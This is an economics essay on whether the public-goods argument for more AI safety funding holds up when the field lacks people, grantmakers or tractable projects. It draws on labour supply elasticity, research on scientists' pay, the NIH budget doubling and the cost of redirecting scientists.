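If researchers publish a reliable way to tell when an AI system is lying, any company can use it without leaving less for the others, and people who never paid for the research are safer. Economists call something with these two features a public good and usually expect private buyers to pay for too little of it. Advocates of more spending on AI safety research often rely on this argument. A shortage of people, grantmakers or good projects may defeat it, depending on which of these the field lacks.

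### Samuelson's condition

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should provide. Only one person can eat a loaf of bread, so a loaf is worth baking if that person values it at more than it costs. Everyone shares a public good. According to Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson therefore added together what each person would give up for a little more of it. Society should keep providing the good until that total has fallen to the cost of one more unit:

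MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the first person's benefit from one more unit, MB₂ is the second person's, and so on, and MC is the cost of that unit.

Suppose another safety project costs $1 million and is worth a tenth of a cent to each of the world's eight billion people. The total benefit is $8 million, so the project should go ahead. But no individual would pay $1 million to gain a tenth of a cent. An AI company that would earn an extra $300,000 from a safer product wouldn't pay either. A government that cares only about its own citizens, who make up 4% of the world's population, would count only $320,000 of the benefit and would also refuse.

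Asking everyone to contribute what the project is worth to them does not solve this, because each person can claim to value it less and rely on others to pay. Samuelson showed that markets and voluntary contributions both fail for this reason, but he did not offer a method that works. A donor who cares about everyone can add up what the project is worth to each person, but has to guess those amounts.

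Companies have particular reasons to spend too little on AI safety. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who own no shares in the company, and the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Its competitors can also use whatever it publishes. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences*, consider such knowledge spillovers the strongest argument for subsidising research, especially basic research. They add that when knowledge crosses borders easily, the case for national subsidies is weaker and the case for global ones is stronger.

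Samuelson's early critics objected that few things governments pay for are pure public goods, and he agreed that most are a blend of public and private. Safety research is also a blend. A company gains most of the benefit of stopping its chatbot from insulting customers, so it has good reason to pay for that work itself. It gains much less from a theory of how to align systems that a competitor may build in ten years. The public-goods argument is therefore much stronger for some safety research than for the rest.

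The condition compares the benefit of more research with its cost. It does not cover how much research another dollar buys, which a shortage of people can limit.

### How much of a bigger budget goes into pay

Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001) starts from the fact that spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay. If the total number of researchers is fixed, doubling every employer's budget doubles pay and adds no research.

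How far the number can grow depends on the supply elasticity, *e*, which is the percentage rise in the number of people offering to do a job when its pay rises by 1%. If *L* is the number of researchers, *w* their pay, *B* the budget and *a* a constant, then:

L = a × w^e

B = w × L

The first equation can be turned round to give the pay needed to attract *L* people, w = (L/a)^(1/e). Putting this into the second gives a budget proportional to L^(1 + 1/e), and so:

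L is proportional to B^(e/(1 + e))

When *e* is 0.5, the exponent is one third, so doubling the budget multiplies the number of researchers by the cube root of two, or 1.26. The rest of the increase goes into higher pay.

For a field of 1,000 researchers who each earn $240,000, doubling the budget from $240 million to $480 million has these effects:

| Supply elasticity | Researchers afterwards | Pay afterwards | Cost of adding one researcher to the original 1,000 |
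|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $480,000 | no sum is enough |
| 0.5 | 1,260 | $381,000 | $720,000 |
| 1 | 1,414 | $339,000 | $480,000 |
| 2 | 1,587 | $302,000 | $360,000 |

The last column follows from the formula *w*(1 + 1/*e*). With an elasticity of 0.5, attracting 0.1% more researchers requires raising pay by 0.2%. That is $480 for each of the 1,000 people already in the field, or $480,000 in all. Adding the newcomer's $240,000 salary makes $720,000, three times the salary. The 80,000 Hours calculation, in which an eleventh employee costs about twice the old salary, corresponds to *e* = 1.

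These figures assume that the whole budget goes on salaries and that everyone gets the same pay. A funder who can offer more to newcomers alone, for example through a career-change grant, pays less than the table shows.

A single elasticity is also too simple for this field. Beginners are plentiful at current pay, as the number of applications to MATS shows, but the supply of people who can supervise them is probably far less elastic, at least within a year. There seems to be no published estimate of *e* for AI safety researchers. Comparing growth in their pay and number would not provide one, because AI companies have been bidding for the same people.

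### Who bears the cost of higher pay

When the budget doubles and *e* is 0.5, the field spends an extra $240 million. About $141 million of that goes to raises for the 1,000 people already in the field, and $99 million goes to the 260 newcomers. The raises are a transfer from the donor to the researchers and don't use up any labour or equipment.

The real cost to society is the work the 260 newcomers would have done elsewhere. If people move as soon as safety research pays as much as their old work was worth, the first newcomer gives up work worth about $240,000 a year and the last about $381,000. Together they give up work worth $80 million a year, a third of the extra budget. In general, the share is e/(1 + e), where e is the elasticity, so it would be two thirds with an elasticity of 2.

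Suppose each extra researcher produces $500,000 of benefit a year, counting everyone in the world. The 260 newcomers then produce $130 million, and society gains because they gave up only $80 million. But the donor has spent $240 million to produce that $130 million, and may know of another cause where the money would do more. A shortage of people can therefore be a good reason for a donor to give elsewhere, even if the world has too little safety research.

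The loss from raising researchers' pay depends on what the donor would have done with the money otherwise. If the donor would have bought malaria nets, part of the loss falls on the people who go without them. If the donor would have left the money invested for ten years, the loss is smaller and harder to see.

Governments cannot ignore the transfer either. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states Samuelson's rule for taxes that do not distort people's choices, but most taxes do. If raising each dollar of tax costs the economy another 30 cents, raising $240 million costs $72 million on top of the $80 million in lost work. The total of $152 million exceeds the $130 million benefit, so the expansion is no longer worthwhile.

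### What research spending did to scientists' pay

The best-known evidence on this effect comes from Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, which compared US government research spending with scientists' and engineers' pay in a large household survey. He found that more spending raised pay significantly, particularly for specialists in defence-related fields. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research spending works may therefore be 30 to 50% too high.

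Romer reports Goolsbee's figures for the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Goolsbee estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Postrel (1999) writes in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that Goolsbee's data covered 1968 to 1994, and that civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rises. This makes it less likely that pay was rising for all technical workers.

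If the money available to pay physicists and aeronautical engineers also rose by 11%, the formula above implies elasticities of about 0.7 for physicists and 1.1 for aeronautical engineers. These estimates are rough and probably too low, because the build-up was military and so spending on these two groups probably grew faster than federal research spending as a whole.

The supply of labor for safety research should be more elastic than it was for physics in the 1980s. The government was a major employer of physicists, while safety nonprofits employ a tiny share of the world's machine-learning researchers and engineers. They can therefore recruit good engineers without noticeably raising pay across that workforce. Goolsbee's result applies better to experienced mentors, who are few and take years to train.

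Goolsbee also found that employers who got no government money had to pay more for the same scientists, so they did less research of their own. Similarly, university groups and government institutes with fixed pay scales may lose staff if philanthropists raise pay at nonprofits. A count of new hires at nonprofits would then overstate how much the field had grown.

Public research can still be a good investment even if higher pay wastes a large part of the budget. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied what followed significant changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five large US agencies. They found that increases in nondefence research led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run, with implied returns of 140 to 210%. Even if those returns were 50% too high, the upper end of Goolsbee's correction, the true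 figures would be about 93 to 140%.

### Paying for supply

Romer proposed paying to train more scientists. He argued that for 20 years American policy had subsidised companies' demand for researchers without checking whether universities could supply them. About 12% of white students entered university planning to study natural sciences, but only 8% of white graduates had studied them. For engineering, the figures were 9% and 5%. He suspected that universities discouraged some of these students. At a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English.

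Students also knew little about the careers on offer. Romer's assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none sent the distribution of their graduates' salaries, even after a follow-up request. Seven of ten business schools included salary information in their application packets. If students don't know what a career pays, higher pay will not attract many of them.

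Foreign students responded much more than Americans when universities offered more places. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American citizens earning doctorates in natural sciences and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of noncitizens doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000. A shortage in one country's labour market may therefore ease quickly if employers can recruit abroad, so visas and remote work are worth paying for in AI safety.

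Romer proposed grants to universities for training more science undergraduates, exams that measured what students had learned, and a new kind of graduate fellowship. Dugoua (2025), in *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, likewise suggests that policies to train people may be the most direct way to increase innovation. AI safety funders already pay for thousands of places in training programmes, so Romer's criticism applies less to them than to the American government of the 1990s, but his point about information still applies. A fellowship could survey all its graduates, including those who left the field, and publish what they did next. This would help applicants judge the career and might raise *e* at little expense.

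Romer considered the reply that research also needs equipment. If equipment is easy to buy, a subsidy can increase research even when the number of scientists is fixed. He thought it would then be cheaper to subsidise equipment directly, and noted that equipment made up only 5 to 7% of university research spending. AI safety research may be very different, since the proposed grants to automate it would go mostly on computing power and running the research. To the extent that AI systems can do useful safety research, funders can buy more of it with a bigger budget even when *e* is zero.

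### When the NIH budget doubled

AI safety's sudden growth has a closer precedent in US biomedical research. Freeman and Van Reenen studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the field's main public funder, whose budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion between 1998 and 2003. The increase was 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and 66% after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research. Research costs therefore rose only about 6% more than consumer prices, which suggests that a small part of the money went to higher pay.

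Most of the money seems to have bought more research labour, especially from postdocs, researchers with a doctorate who usually work in someone else's laboratory. Their number grew quickly, while the number of senior scientists running laboratories barely changed. Much of the growth came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. The supply of junior researchers in this field seems to respond much more to funding than the supply of independent senior posts does.

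Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate. They also cite a comparison between scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 and those who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, though the difference was larger for younger scientists. But nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money, and papers may have improved in ways that can't be measured by counting them.

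The trouble came when growth stopped, because universities had hired as though it would continue. NIH spending fell by 6.6% after inflation between 2004 and 2007, just as the people hired during the boom were applying for their own grants. The success rate for previously funded applicants dropped from 35.1% in 2003 to 23.6% in 2006, and for first-time applicants from 20.5% to 14.7%.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommend slower growth, because rapid growth disrupts the laboratories that have to hire, train and buy equipment. Suppose the disruption each year rises with the square of the number of research groups added that year. Adding five groups in a single year then causes 25 units of disruption, while adding the same five over five years, one a year, causes a total of five.

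Coefficient Giving expects to nearly triple its commitments to AI safety in one year, which is much faster than the NIH's growth. It can reduce the danger by spreading grants over several years, as it has done for Redwood Research and Epoch AI. But slow growth has a drawback that medical research faced less. If AI will transform the world within five years, a group that starts in the fifth year may be too late to help, so some disruption is worth accepting.

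Short timelines also weaken Freeman and Van Reenen's case for favouring younger researchers over equally good older ones. They argue that a grant produces findings and makes the researcher more skilled, and that the young have longer to use the skill. This advantage matters much less to a funder who expects the important decisions to be made within three years.

### Changing what scientists work on

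AI safety could also grow if established scientists were persuaded to switch to it. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) summarises research in which Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject. He used NIH competitions that offered $2 million to $3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He measured how closely each topic resembled a scientist's earlier publications, then looked at who applied. This let him infer how large a grant scientists needed before they would move a given distance from their earlier work.

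He estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million in funding to change direction by 30%, a size of change he often saw in the data. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the topic mattered much more than the money. Being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic affected whether a scientist applied roughly 100 times as much as being closer than 80% of them.

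Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their work moved towards the topic the NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Most of the $4 million would pay for research, so it is not a bribe. Myers (2020) adds in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted competitions may attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Redirecting people may therefore be worthwhile even if it is expensive.

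Machine-learning researchers probably need less money to switch to safety than Myers's estimate suggests. They can often keep the same tools and run the same kinds of experiment, while a biologist who changes subject may need new animals, equipment and staff. The economists funded by the Alignment Project are also staying close to their earlier work, since they are applying their existing theory to AI systems. Myers's estimate is a better guide to the cost of drawing established mathematicians or physicists into the problem Nate Soares considers central, because few of them have suitable earlier work. A funder who wants them to stay should plan to support them for much longer than one grant.

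### Training, shared problems and evaluation are public goods too

A shortage of trained people may itself be the result of a public-goods problem. Suppose training a junior researcher would take $100,000 of a nonprofit's senior researchers' time and add $300,000 to the value of the junior's later safety work. If there is a one in four chance that the junior stays, the nonprofit can expect to get back only $75,000, so it will not do the training, even though the field as a whole would gain $200,000 after the cost of the training.

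Every other nonprofit faces the same calculation, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to train people. Employers told MATS that they hire only people who need almost no supervision, and this could be part of the reason. Each employer's choice is sensible, but together they produce too few experienced researchers. Higher salaries alone would not solve the problem, because they also make it easier for another employer to hire the trainee away. A donor who pays for the senior researchers' time does not need the trainee to stay at a particular nonprofit.

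Training is partly a private good and partly a public one. An hour a mentor spends with one junior can't be spent with another, and juniors gain skills that can raise their own pay. If higher pay were the only benefit, they could borrow to pay for the training themselves. But the main benefit of good safety research goes to everyone else, so trainees who consider only their future earnings will want too little training in it.

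Shared research problems come closer to Samuelson's pure public good. Once somebody has clearly described an unsolved problem, or built a test on which groups can compare their methods, a thousand teams can use it as easily as one. The person who did this may have given up months of work on their own papers, and gets little beyond credit. Researchers will therefore tend to do too little of this work unless somebody pays them. A test can still become less useful if people start to design methods around its weaknesses, so a funder may have to keep paying for new ones.

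Grant evaluation has the same structure. Suppose ten donors each plan to give $200,000, and a $50,000 investigation of possible recipients would make each donor's gift do 10% more good. The investigation is worth $20,000 to each donor, so none of them will pay for it alone. It is worth $200,000 to the ten donors together, four times its cost. A donor can also wait for someone else to investigate and then copy their decision.

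Publishing evaluations would let more donors use them. But referees speak less freely when applicants may read their comments, and a public rejection could ruin a small group, so funders have some good reasons not to publish. A funder could still share its evaluations privately with other donors, or publish only the positive ones. Without some sharing, ten foundations may each pay someone to answer the same questions about the same applicant.

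Donors who want to correct the underfunding of public goods should consider more than research projects. When the field lacks people or grantmakers, the most underfunded public good may be whatever would produce more of them.

### Which arguments survive

The case for more spending combines three arguments that people often conflate: that the world does too little safety research, that larger research budgets would produce much more of it, and that donors should give more to the funds and foundations that already support it. The three versions of the "talent, not money" claim weaken different arguments.

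| If the claim is true | What changes | Argument it undermines | Spending that may still be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay attracts few people | another unit of research costs more | larger research budgets produce much more research | training, managers, recruitment from abroad, computing power |
| Nobody can direct the money fast enough | money waits before it buys research | giving to a large foundation helps now | evaluation, new funders, gifts to projects a donor can judge directly |
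| The next project achieves little | everyone's benefits from another unit shrink | the world does too little safety research | a search for better directions, or policy work |

A shortage of people does not change the benefit side of Samuelson's condition. If the optimal number of researchers is 5,000 and the field has 1,000, a low elasticity of supply means that the field cannot reach 5,000 quickly or cheaply. It may also lower the optimum somewhat, because each additional recruit gives up more valuable work than the last. But the field would still be too small, and training would be worth paying for as long as it produced researchers in time.

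A shortage of grantmakers weakens the argument even less, because it affects how money gets from donors to researchers, and a wealthy donor can set up another route. The shortage does make a gift to an overloaded foundation less valuable this year, even if the foundation eventually spends the money well.

Low tractability is the serious threat to the public-goods case, because it reduces the benefits that justified the spending. If a project costs $1 million and everyone in the world together would gain only $500,000 from it, it should not go ahead. Private companies' refusal to pay for it doesn't change this, because a market can provide little of something without society needing more of it.

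The greater the danger, the lower tractability can be before more spending stops being worthwhile. A $1 billion programme that lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in 100,000 would save an expected 80,000 of today's eight billion people, at $12,500 each. If it lowered the chance by one in 100 million, it would save an expected 80 people, at $12.5 million each. The first would be cheap by the standards of rich governments, but the second would be hard to justify without also counting future generations.

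No experiment can distinguish between those two probabilities, so this calculation cannot by itself justify more spending on safety research. An advocate of almost any project against extinction could assume a chance of success too small to test and still calculate a large expected benefit. The doubts about research directions described earlier therefore matter even to someone who is sure that the danger is enormous. A safety project could also do harm by making AI more capable and bringing dangerous systems closer. That harm should count as a negative benefit in Samuelson's sum, and the right amount to spend on such a project may be nothing.

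### Where the new people come from

More spending on AI safety also takes people away from other work. The calculation with 260 newcomers allowed for this by assuming that each person's old work was worth what it paid. That is a reasonable guess for someone who wrote accounting software, but it is too low for someone who studied how to prevent pandemics, because that work is also a public good and its benefits may far exceed the salary.

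The guess is too high for someone whose old job was making AI systems more capable. That work may have benefits, such as better medicines, but people who fear catastrophe think it also leaves less time to make AI safe. In their view, it is worth less to the world than the pay suggests and may do more harm than good.

Suppose ten people each leave a job that pays $300,000 to do safety research. Three were working on pandemics and produced $600,000 of benefit each, five wrote ordinary software worth $300,000 each, and two sped up AI and did $300,000 of net harm each. Society gives up (3 × $600,000) + (5 × $300,000) − (2 × $300,000), or $2.7 million, when they leave. That is slightly less than the $3 million they earned, because the pandemic work was worth $900,000 more than it paid and the AI work was worth $1.2 million less. If one of the two AI developers had worked on pandemics instead,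 the total would be $3.6 million.

The gain from hiring AI developers is smaller if their employers can replace them. If a company fills a vacancy with someone 90% as productive, AI development slows by only a tenth of one researcher's work. Part of the loss also shifts to the employer the replacement left. Rare specialists are harder to replace, so hiring them loses less of its effect, but they also cost a nonprofit the most.

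People also move in the other direction. Many of Anthropic's first fellows stayed at the company, and even someone who joins a company's safety team may help the company sell a more capable product or may later change jobs within it. A donor who pays for training should therefore count former trainees who end up speeding up AI as a loss, not merely as people who left the field.

To estimate the net effect, a funder would need to know what recruits would otherwise have done. Recruiting the MATS fellows who said they might have done independent alignment research anyway took little away from other fields, but most recruits are not in that group. A funder could learn more by surveying recruits about the specific job each one turned down, then asking those employers whether they had found someone else.
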